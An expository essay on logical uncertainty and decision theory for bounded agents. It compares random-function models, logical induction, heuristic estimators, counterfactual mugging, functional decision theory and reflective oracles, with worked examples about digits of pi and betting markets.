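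Hacking's condition depends on what a person has actually noticed, which is realistic but hard to state precisely. Gaifman's is precise, but it treats the agent as a perfect reasoner within the set, much as awareness logic does with the statements an agent is aware of. Both conditions rule out some combinations of probabilities, but neither determines which of the remaining ones to use. Garrabrant and colleagues criticize proposals like Hacking's for this, because they relax the probability rules until someone proves an implication but leave open what to believe in the meantime.

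### A random function as a starting point

The random-function model gives specific probabilities for Bob to assign. If a program computes a function H with one-bit outputs, Bob gives "H(c) = 1" probability 1/2 until he queries c. The uniform distribution over functions is his prior, which describes his opinions before he has any evidence, and each query stands for running the program once. Halpern and colleagues had a different use in mind, which was analyzing protocols.

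The prior obeys all the ordinary rules of probability, unlike probabilities over unrestricted impossible worlds. For example, Bob gives probability 1/4 to "H(b) and H(c) are both 1" and probability 1 to "H(c) is 0 or 1".

The prior's weakness is that it makes the values at different inputs independent. Suppose H is 1 at odd inputs and 0 at even ones, and Bob queries inputs 1 to 1,000. Half of the functions that agree with the answers have the value 1 at input 1,001, so he still gives that value probability 1/2, and he would be just as uncertain about the next input after another thousand answers.

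A modeler can fix this case by changing the distribution over runs. Suppose the alternating function gets an extra probability of 1/1,000 and the rest is spread evenly over all functions. After ten answers that fit the pattern, Bob's probability that the next one will fit is about 0.75. After twenty, it is 0.9995. But the modeler has to think of the pattern in advance. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964, removes that requirement by giving some initial probability to every computable pattern, and more to simpler ones. Its predictions are excellent, but no computer program can calculate them.

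A uniform prior can also give the wrong starting probability. Among numbers close to 10¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 230 is prime. Someone who has no time to test such a number should assign a probability of about 1/230 to its being prime, or 1/115 if it is odd. A model that treats the labels "prime" and "not prime" as equally likely gives 1/2 in both cases.

### Probabilities as prices

In logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues set a condition on how a reasoner's probabilities may change over time, instead of choosing a prior over functions. They treat these probabilities as market prices. The reasoner's probability for a sentence φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the price at which it must buy and sell shares in φ that day. Each share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Some computer program must be able to generate the whole sequence of prices.

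A theorem prover runs in the background, and by day n it has proved a finite set of sentences Dₙ, such as all the theorems of arithmetic that have a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares each day in response to the prices. For example, one trader buys whichever of φ and "not not φ" is cheaper and sells the other. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

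Many shares depend on sentences that the theorem prover has not yet settled. The definition values these shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that agrees with Dₙ and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Garrabrant and colleagues call these assignments worlds. A world can obey propositional logic and still assign "true" to a false sentence of arithmetic. In this respect worlds resemble impossible runs, although the 2016 paper does not draw this comparison. As the theorem prover establishes more sentences, it rules out more worlds.

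A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, counting every day and all the worlds that remain on that day. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet the criterion is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share every day, and the theorem prover proves the sentence on day 10. Until then, the trader has risked at most $5. After that, every share it buys is certain to be worth $1, so its profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. The trader therefore exploits the market, so a logical inductor cannot keep this price forever.

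A trader can also profit without finding out which sentences are true. Suppose the theorem prover establishes "φ or ψ" but never settles either one. A trader who has bought ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent $5. At least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

The criterion weakens the traditional ban on Dutch books. A bookmaker who knows one theorem can still win a single bet against a logical inductor, but no efficient strategy can keep winning indefinitely at limited risk.

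### What follows from the criterion

The price of every sentence converges, because if the price of φ kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. The limiting prices obey all the laws of probability, and every theorem has a limiting price of $1, so logical omniscience returns, but only in the limit of infinite time.

A logical inductor can recognize a pattern of truths long before the theorem prover confirms the individual cases. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. Running the program on input n would prove the sentence "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2". These sentences are easy to write down even if the runs take longer and longer. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If prices stayed noticeably below $1 for infinitely many of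 the sentences, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof and collect $1.

Even when a logical inductor has no idea which of the three outputs is correct for a given input, its probabilities for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" will eventually add up to nearly 1. It has to learn this constraint, whereas a random function satisfies it from the start because the modeler specifies the possible outputs.

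### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion for any computable theorem prover. The algorithm simulates the traders and chooses prices that leave them almost nothing to gain.

The algorithm lists every efficiently computable trader by pairing each possible program with each polynomial time limit. It then makes a version of each trader for each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, scaling down any trade that could lose more than the budget in some remaining world. It combines these versions into one large trader, giving the version of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). Only the first n traders take part on day n.

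With these weights, all the versions together can lose at most $2. If any single trader could exploit the market, its unlimited gains would outweigh the others' losses, and the large trader would exploit the market too. The algorithm therefore only needs to prevent the large trader from exploiting the market.

On day n, the algorithm looks for prices at which the large trader can gain at most $2⁻ⁿ in any world. For example, suppose the trader orders 0.7 − p shares of φ at a price of p dollars, selling if this number is negative. At 70 cents it orders nothing, so it gains nothing. With many sentences, an order for one can depend on the prices of the others, but a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The algorithm finds them by trying one list of prices after another. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, the large trader never gains more than $1 in total, so no efficiently computable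 trader exploits the market.

The fixed-point theorem requires traders' orders to change continuously with prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If a trader bought it at any price below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more, there would be no price at which trading stopped. A trader whose orders change continuously has to move gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither. With one such sentence for each day n, the price a logical inductor gives that day's sentence on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows.

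### Far digits of pi

The result closest to the random-function model concerns sentences whose truth values look random. Suppose one can efficiently write down a series of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, each of which the theorem prover eventually settles. Garrabrant and colleagues call the series pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true sentences approaches p in every infinite subseries that an efficient method can pick out, even with the help of the market's prices. (Their formal definition uses weights between 0 and 1, so a method can also include a sentence partially.) They prove that for such a series,

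Pₙ(φₙ) → p as n → ∞

Suppose p is 10 percent but the price keeps returning to 7 cents. A trader buys a share each time this happens. After a thousand purchases it has spent $70, and about a hundred of the shares pay $1 each, for a profit of about $30. To limit its risk, the trader never holds more than one share's worth of unsettled sentences, so it waits for earlier purchases to settle before buying more. Its profit still grows without limit, which a logical inductor does not allow. If the price is too high, a trader can sell instead.

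The main example uses the Ackermann function. In its usual form, Ack(n, n) is 3, 7 and 61 for n = 1, 2 and 3, but for n = 4 it is far too large to write out in full. The sentence "the Ack(n, n)th digit of pi is a 7" is still short. If no efficient method can pick out a subsequence of these digits in which sevens are more or less common than 10 percent, a logical inductor's probability for the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues assume this condition holds for pi but do not prove it. As the theorem prover calculates each digit, the probability that the digit is a 7 goes to 0 or 1.

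A random function with ten possible outputs also gives each uncomputed digit probability 1/10, but this is because the modeler assumes that the digits are random. A logical inductor reaches the same probability because no efficient strategy can do better. If the digits had an efficiently recognizable pattern, the inductor's probabilities would eventually reflect it, whereas the uniform random function would still give 1/10.

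Groups of related sentences are harder to handle. Another of the paper's examples has groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a group state that the same far digit is even. Someone who cannot predict the digits should give each sentence probability 1/2. But the tenth group contains a billion sentences that are all true or all false, so the fraction of true sentences keeps rising and falling, and the series isn't pseudorandom by the definition above. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the theorem by testing only subseries that include a limited amount of each group before its digit can be calculated. The probabilities then approach 1/2.

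### No deadline

A serious practical weakness of logical induction is that its guarantees apply only in the long run. One can change a logical inductor's prices arbitrarily on any finite number of days and the result still meets the criterion, so the criterion doesn't restrict what a reasoner believes today. For example, a logical inductor could give every sentence probability 0 on day 23.

There is also no computable bound on how long a logical inductor will take to learn a given theorem. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any threshold below $1, and give a day after which the sentence's price would always exceed the threshold if the sentence was provable. We could then search for a proof of the sentence while watching its price. If the sentence had a proof, we would eventually find it. If it had none, its limiting price would be below $1, because logical inductors never become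 certain of unprovable sentences. We would therefore eventually see the price at or below some threshold after the day given for it, and would know that no proof existed. This procedure would decide whether any given sentence was provable, which no program can do for a theory that can describe computations.

The algorithm also searches for prices by brute force, which makes it extremely slow, and we cannot direct it to a question we care about. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their account as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". In a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add that how the algorithm updates probabilities is not very transparent. We can show that it will eventually learn a pattern even if we cannot say how one new proof should change its probabilities.

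A random function is much better in this respect. It gives exact probabilities after any number of queries, and these can be used to bound an attacker's chance of success. Cryptographers need such bounds because a guarantee that an attacker will fail in the limit would not protect anyone's password. The two approaches have nearly opposite strengths, and neither is a complete theory of logical uncertainty.

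### Are fixed facts random?

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a 2020 report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, objects that treating the outputs of deterministic computations as random events conflates uncertainty with randomness. Critch also co-invented logical induction, so he does not reject probabilities for mathematical statements.

Unlike the outcome of a coin toss, the 87,653rd digit of pi could not have been different. If a random function assigns probability 1/10 to "the digit is a 7", that number is not the chance of anything happening.

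However, a probability can describe someone's information instead of a chance event. Once a deck has been shuffled, the top card is fixed, but a player who has not seen it should still give the ace of spades probability 1/52. Likewise, in the random-function model, H is fixed in each run and the probabilities describe what Bob knows about it. This answers the charge of simple confusion, but a critic can reply that the deck was shuffled at random, while pi was not produced by a random process.

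Recent work on information gives a partial answer to the critic. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that the randomness of data depends on the observer's computing power. They consider every program that can predict the data within a time limit, and choose the one that minimizes

length of the program + expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its predictions

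The length of this best program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can learn. The remaining bits are the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 is low in both. A long series of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

Finzi and colleagues prove that to an observer limited to polynomial time, the output of a pseudorandom generator is almost the same as coin tosses. For example, if a secure generator stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million bits, those bits look to the observer almost like a million coin tosses.

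| Measure | Approximate value for the million bits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary (Shannon) entropy | 128 bits |
| Time-bounded entropy | a million bits |
| Epiplexity | a small constant |

The ordinary measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who has nothing left to learn once they know the seed. For an observer with limited computing power who doesn't know the seed, a model that treats every bit as random is close to the best available.

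This result supports random functions with a secret key, but it doesn't cover pi, because the theorem assumes a random seed. If the seed is a known constant, a short program can contain it and print all million bits quickly, so the string no longer counts as highly random.

Logical induction gives a better answer for facts that are fixed. The pi example involves no seed, shuffle or other chance event, but a probability of 10 percent is correct in the sense that an efficient trader could exploit a reasoner whose probabilities did not approach it. So whether an agent should have probabilities for fixed facts doesn't depend on whether those facts are random.

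Part of the objection still holds, though. A random function gives each unknown value a probability, but it also makes all the values independent, which can be false in ways that a limited reasoner could discover. Two examples are the alternating function and the published hash function that has a special output at its own description.

### Presuming independence

One response is to treat independence as a default that a good argument can overturn. Mathematicians often reason this way about problems they cannot solve. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions a heuristic argument that Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam gave in 1971 for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

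A simple version of the argument estimates the number of solutions with a and b between N and 2N. There are about N² such pairs, and for each of them aⁿ + bⁿ is roughly as large as Nⁿ. Among numbers of that size, the fraction that are nth powers is about N/Nⁿ. If we presume that aⁿ + bⁿ is as likely as other numbers of that size to be an nth power, the expected number of solutions is about N² × N/Nⁿ = N³⁻ⁿ, apart from a constant factor. We can then add up the estimates for the ranges from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on.

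| Exponent n | Expected solutions between N and 2N | Prediction | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about N | infinitely many | infinitely many |
| 3 | about the same in every range | infinitely many | none |
| 4 | about 1/N | at most a few | none |

The method does well for n = 2 and n = 4 but fails for n = 3, because sums of two cubes have special algebraic properties that the count leaves out. A good reasoner would start from this estimate and correct it after learning about those properties.

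*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) looks for a heuristic estimator, a general procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The estimator should accept valid uses of the presumption of independence without accepting spurious arguments. The paper describes a simple attempt that proves inadequate, and presents the problem as open.

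*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) solves one case. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights and applies a fixed function to every result. Wu and colleagues choose the weights at random, keep them fixed, and estimate the network's average output over random inputs. The weights determine this average, but calculating it exactly is usually infeasible. The standard method is to run the network on many random inputs and take the mean.

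Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and, without running the network, estimates layer by layer the averages of the numbers inside it and the correlations between them. More precise versions also track relationships among three or four numbers at a time. The method mostly treats higher-order relationships as zero, much as the Fermat argument leaves out any special connection between sums and powers.

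Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of a fixed depth, this is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width if the desired error is small enough. The proof assumes that the fixed functions between layers are polynomials. In experiments with networks 256 units wide, sampling's mean squared error was about 1,000 times that of the best versions with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times with four, for the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

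The choice of what to ignore affects the method's accuracy. Two different units in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, but every unit is perfectly correlated with itself. A version of the method that ignored each unit's correlation with itself had an error that did not shrink as the networks became wider.

The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. For events that happen about twice in a million trials, its typical error was under 30 percent, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. That many samples would usually not include such an event, so sampling would estimate its probability as zero.

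This kind of estimate uses information that the random-function model leaves out. Wu and colleagues estimate how one particular network behaves from its weights, and they distinguish this from the more common problem of averaging over all possible weights. A random function represents someone who makes no use of the program and averages over every function that the program might have computed. None of these papers discusses run-dependent functions, but a heuristic estimator could describe an agent who has read a program and reasoned about it without running it.

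So far, the guarantees cover only networks with random weights, for which weak correlations are a safe assumption. Training gives the weights a structure that the method would have to find. Wu and colleagues suggest separating trained weights into a structured part and a random part, and expect that an estimator would need to know how training selected the weights. They conjecture that, with this information, reasoning of this kind can match any other way of estimating a quantity. If so, one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by analyzing the two programs and the rules of chess, without having them play.

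## What do these models offer a theory of ideal agents?

An agent may need to predict what programs will do, including its own. A negotiating program may face a copy of itself, or programmers who have read its code and can guess what it will do. Agent foundations, the field that studies what idealized agents are and how they should reason, deals largely with such cases. Logical omniscience is an even bigger problem there than in cryptography, because an omniscient agent that knows its own program also knows its decisions before it makes them.

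### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two agents. Alexei plays a video game from the outside. He can hold the whole game in his head and work out where every sequence of button presses leads. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and cannot hold all of it in her head. Even if she knew the laws of physics and the exact initial state of the universe, she could infer their consequences only roughly.

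Standard probability theory does not suit Emmy. To test a hypothesis against an observation, she needs to know how probable the hypothesis makes that observation, but she may be unable to compute this. She also has to rely on her future self, as someone visiting a new city does when they plan a route but leave the individual steps for later. This kind of trust doesn't arise for a logically omniscient agent, because if she knows that her future self will act rationally, she already knows exactly what it will do.

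Emmy also has trouble comparing her present options. Suppose she may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and knows from her own program that she will take the $10. To compare the two, she needs the expected value conditional on taking the $5. But she gives taking the $5 probability 0, so the usual formula for conditional expectation divides zero by zero.

Agents that are not omniscient can run into similar trouble. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that chooses between the bills by searching for proofs. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If the agent can find a proof of P, it takes the $5 and gets $5. The second half of P is then trivially true, because the agent doesn't take the $10. A proof of P would therefore make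 P true, and the agent's own logic can prove this. By Löb's theorem, P then has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the smaller bill.

Demski and Garrabrant conclude that omniscience makes this problem unavoidable for an agent, but that giving up omniscience does not eliminate it. Run-dependent functions partly solve the problem, although Demski and Garrabrant do not discuss them. Suppose the agent's decision varies between runs, and in every run it receives the bill it takes. In some runs it takes the $10 and gets $10, so it does not know P. The drawback, as with a public cipher, is that the model has to treat the agent as if it did not have its own program.

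### When the coin is a digit of pi

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov proposed a decision problem called counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor named Omega tosses a coin. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even. The agent knows these rules but has not yet calculated the digit, which is 8.

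| Policy | If the digit is even | If the digit is odd | Expected value before the calculation | Value once the agent knows the digit is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The expected value of paying is ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. Paying is the better policy for any agent that gives "odd" a probability above 1/101, or about 1 percent. After the calculation, paying only loses $100.

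A model with runs can represent both values. The first is an average over all runs, including those in which the digit is odd. The second is an average over the runs that still agree with the agent's local state after the calculation. But the model does not determine which average the agent should act on. The agent knows that the digit is 8 whether or not it pays, so the dispute is only about what it should choose.

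*Embedded Agency* describes a card game that has the same structure and makes paying easier to understand. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she always shows low cards, she loses nothing on them, but Bob infers that any hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on each high card. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always says ½ and she always loses 25 cents. Before the draw, she would therefore want to commit to hiding a low card, even though showing it would save her 25 cents.

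Updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai, makes this a general rule that the agent should do whatever would have seemed best before the observation. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call the method policy selection. The agent chooses a plan for responding to every possible observation, then follows it. With an ordinary coin, an agent following this rule pays Omega. The dispute is over whether the rule also applies to a mathematical fact that the agent has since worked out.

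### Should an agent honor its earlier ignorance?

The main argument for paying, from the forum post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, concerns a program that writes its own successor. The first program cannot calculate the digit, but the successor will be able to. The first program decides only whether the successor pays, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. A program that is willing to bet on digits of pi should accept. If an agent should always act as it would have committed itself to act, the successor must pay even when the answer looks as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. It would have to keep a fixed "logical prior" forever and continue to care about worlds it has proved impossible. The post presents this conclusion as startling and asks how to escape it.

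One commenter on the post replies that learning a digit of pi differs from seeing a coin land. An agent that sees the coin land learns which of several possible worlds it is in, while an agent that learns the digit learns something about all of those worlds. Learning the digit therefore gives the agent reason to reassess the whole plan, and the commenter tentatively concludes that the agent should not pay.

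Another commenter objects that the problem is not well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega must determine what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even. But an agent that checked the digit correctly would have found that it was odd.

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* answers this by having Omega replace the part of the agent's program that calculates whether the digit is odd with the opposite answer, then run the altered program. This works well if the calculation occupies one identifiable place in the code. A critic asks in the comments what Omega should do if the "coin" is whether 0 is even. Almost everything the agent knows about numbers depends on that fact, so there is no obvious part to replace. The critic argues that the result would depend on the details of Omega's own program. By contrast, there is an objective answer to what the agent would do if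 someone *told* it that the digit was even, since Omega can run the program on that input.

The random-function model makes the problem well defined by treating a calculation as a query whose answer enters the agent's local state from outside. If the agent's program fixes an action for each local state, Omega can look up the action that follows the answer "even". For an agent that works out the digit itself, the model therefore assumes an answer to the hardest part of the question.

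Participants in the discussion agree more readily about agents that cannot calculate the digit. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a summary of ideas from a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, such an agent should agree to pay. Whether a more capable agent should pay depends largely on whose ignorance counts. If the coin were the statement "1 = 1", no earlier version of the agent would have accepted the bet, because it would already have known the outcome.

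The successor argument is sound as advice to a designer who does not yet know the digit. It binds an agent that already knows the digit only if the agent also accepts that it should act as it would have committed itself to act. Even then, the principle is hard to apply because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, policy selection requires the earlier, less capable self to solve the larger problem. With two actions and ten possible observations, that self must choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans instead of two actions. It must also foresee every situation, which an agent smaller than its world cannot do.

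### If the decision function had a different output

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should ask what would follow if its decision function, the mathematical function that turns its beliefs and goals into an action, had a different output. In one of the paper's examples, an agent and her psychological twin reason identically in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

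Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what her action causes. Her choice has no effect on her twin, and defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does, so she defects. Under functional decision theory, she imagines both of them acting on whatever the shared function returns. She would get $1,000,000 if it returned "cooperate" and $1,000 if it returned "defect", so she cooperates.

But a fixed function has only one output for each input. If the twins' function returns "cooperate", it can't return "defect", just as 6288 + 1048 can't equal anything but 7336. The theory therefore needs counterpossibles, which are claims about what would follow if something impossible were true. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory's main drawback is that it lacks a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. They consider this a technical problem, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what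 would follow if a conjecture were false, even when it may be impossible for the conjecture to be false.

Impossible runs look like a natural way to represent these suppositions, although neither the paper on functional decision theory nor the 2017 paper on authentication draws the comparison. The decision function D can vary between runs, returning "cooperate" in some and "defect" in others. Each run has a single table for D, so the twins always receive the same output. They each get $1,000,000 in the runs where both cooperate and $1,000 in the runs where both defect.

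The twins' choices match because both use D. A predictor might instead use a different program, E, that always agrees with D, much as two calculators of different design give the same sums. If the modeler lets D and E vary independently, they disagree in some runs, and the agent has no reason to think that the predictor's forecast is correlated with her choice. The modeler can require E to equal D in every run, but the construction includes no rule for when to do so.

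It is also unclear which other facts should change along with the output. Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, is an example. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Suppose the predictor is always right. Suppose also, in a variation that is not in the literature, that the agent's program takes only the closed box if the 10,000th digit of pi is even and both boxes if it is odd, and that a stranger has promised the agent $2,000,000 if the digit is odd.

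Since the digit is 8, the program takes one box and the agent gets $1,000,000. In a run where the program takes both boxes, either the digit is odd or the program breaks its own rule.

| What changes along with the output | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The digit of pi | $1,000,000 | $2,001,000 |
| The program's rule, but not the digit | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The first row favors taking both boxes, as though the agent could alter pi by choosing. The second row seems right, but it requires runs in which the program does not do what its code specifies. Both kinds of run are consistent with propositional logic, so the modeler cannot decide which to include by logic alone.

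Yudkowsky and Soares would reach the second row by using a graph whose arrows show which facts depend on which. Changing the output changes only the facts downstream of it, so the digit, which is upstream, stays the same. But they take the graph as given, and say that finding such dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory. Soares and Fallenstein had already noted that it was unclear how to encode logical relations in a graph, or how to carry a change through it.

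Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a version without a graph, which would use probabilities conditional on the decision function's output. This version needs a definition of probability given a false mathematical statement, which they did not have. A distribution over runs provides that definition for any function the modeler lets vary, because the function's false outputs occur in runs with positive probability. But conditioning preserves every correlation in the distribution, so if the digit and the output vary together, it leads to the mistaken advice in the first row. Impossible runs make the suppositions consistent, but the modeler still has to decide what each supposition includes.

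### Putting a price on computation

An agent that cannot calculate everything also has to decide what is worth calculating. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) model this choice in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*. The agent chooses a Turing machine, an idealized computer program, whose output determines the action. The agent's utility depends on the outcome and on the machine's complexity, which may be its running time, its memory use, or how hard it is to think of.

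In their main example, the agent receives a number and must say whether it is prime. A right answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and "pass" earns $1. Some added figures show how the cost of computation affects the choice. If the number is drawn uniformly from those below 2⁴⁰, about 3.7 percent of which are prime, a machine that always answers "not prime" earns about $925 on average. A perfect test is then worth running only if it costs less than about $75. If instead half of the possible inputs are prime, guessing earns nothing on average, so the agent should run a perfect test if it costs less than $999 and pass if it costs more.

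The model uses a probability distribution over states of nature to represent the agent's uncertainty about which numbers are prime, what each machine will output, and how long it will run. In some states, a composite number counts as prime, or a machine stops when it would really still be running. Halpern, Pass and Seeman identify these states with the impossible worlds of Hintikka and Rantala. The states are even more like the impossible runs that Halpern and other coauthors described in 2017, because the ordinary rules of probability still apply to them.

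The main result is that some apparent biases can be rational. Suppose an agent has to guess a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and earns 1 unit for a correct guess. Each signal about the bit is right 70 percent of the time and costs 0.02 units to read. If the agent decides in advance how many signals to read and follows the majority, its chance of guessing correctly is 78.4 percent with three signals, 83.7 percent with five and 87.4 percent with seven. Going from three to five adds 0.053 units to its expected earnings and costs 0.04, so it is worthwhile. Going from five to seven adds only 0.037 for the same cost. The agent therefore reads five signals and ignores the rest, even if the next twenty would all contradict them. This looks to an observer like giving too much weight to first impressions.

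Accounting for the resources that computation uses also explains why people pay for information that doesn't change their beliefs about what they ultimately want to know. Suppose a safe with a 40-digit binary combination contains a secret worth $1,000,000. Learning the first 20 digits reduces the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. By the standard measure, this information is worthless because it doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the secret.

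A related approach limits memory instead of penalizing computation. Halpern, Pass and Seeman study agents with a small number of internal states in a market that occasionally switches between good and bad. Even an agent who always knew the state of the market could earn at most 0.5 units per round on average. In one simulation, an agent with only five internal states earned more than 0.4.

These models explain behavior well, but they assume a great deal about the agent's beliefs. Halpern and Pass use probability to model the outputs of unfinished computations. Critch and Krueger criticize this, arguing that we cannot expect a bounded agent's estimates to obey the laws of probability, because satisfying those laws takes computation. The agent in the primality example must also pick the best machine from a set. Unless the modeler includes the difficulty of finding a machine in the machine's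 complexity, the model leaves out the computation needed to make this choice.

### Learning which advice to trust

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not use a probability distribution over answers. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions and sees only the reward of the option it picks. For example, one option might pay the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1, while another pays 0.6 for certain. Standard decision theory implies only that the agent should calculate the digit and choose accordingly. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, the sensible choice is the option that pays 0.6.

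The agent chooses an option each time and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. What the agent is uncertain of is which hypotheses to trust. It counts as boundedly rational if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
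- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. To justify rejecting it, the rewards in these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that every day the agent chooses between a new, unpredictable binary digit of pi and a known reward x that changes daily. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises exactly x. Following it always earns x, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times, and its estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The digits average 0.5, so in repeated tests this hypothesis earns more than it promises, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. The same is true of every other promise below 0.5. By the first condition, the agent has to earn what it estimates,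 so on all but a vanishing fraction of days it must choose the digit when x is below 0.5 and x when it is above 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. The hypothesis with the highest affordable bid determines the agent's choice. It pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Small allowances let it bid again later. For example, hypothesis i could receive 1/(n × i²) on day n. Each hypothesis then receives an unlimited amount over time, while the total paid out per day shrinks toward zero. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

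Their main theorems guarantee that the agent's long-run average reward is at least as high as that of any option with a known minimum reward, or with rewards that look random and have a known average. This holds even when the reward depends on the agent's own program. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A deterministic, logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to choose, and would then prefer the other. The boundedly rational agent learns to take 0.5 almost always, because the other option gives 0 whenever the agent tries it.

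Two such agents playing against each other can settle into almost any pattern of play in which each gets more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. They can therefore learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma even though each considers only its present reward, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

The theory avoids the problem of counterpossibles by never assigning a reward to an option the agent did not take. But its agents learn only from repeated trials, so it gives no guidance to an agent that meets Omega once. Like logical induction, it also has no deadline. Oesterheld and colleagues maintain that no theory could specify the best way to use, for example, ten hours of computing on any given problem.

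### Oracles that answer questions about their users

A random oracle returns the values of a function that no agent can affect. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves query the oracle, so its answers must be consistent with what those programs do in response.

An ordinary oracle could not meet this requirement. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output "heads" or "tails", then outputs the opposite of the answer. Either definite answer would be wrong. In *Topological truth predicates* (2014), Benya Fallenstein avoids the contradiction by letting the oracle answer at random when neither alternative is strictly correct. If it answers "heads" half the time, the program outputs "heads" half the time, so neither output is more likely and neither answer is false. No other probability works. If the oracle answered "heads"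 less than half the time, for example, "heads" would be the more likely output, and the oracle would have to answer "heads" every time.

Fallenstein proves that a single oracle can answer all suitable questions consistently, using the same kind of fixed-point theorem that proves that Nash equilibria exist. An agent can then ask the oracle which of two actions has the higher expected utility and follow the answer. These agents play Nash equilibria against one another if they know enough about each other. They therefore defect in the prisoner's dilemma even against an exact copy, which Fallenstein does not present as desirable.

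These oracles are meant to let perfect reasoners model their equals, not to describe limited ones. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, the agents have unlimited processing power and still know every consequence of their beliefs. The oracles give them a solution to the grain of truth problem, which is to find beliefs for the players of a game that assign positive probability to what the other players will actually do.

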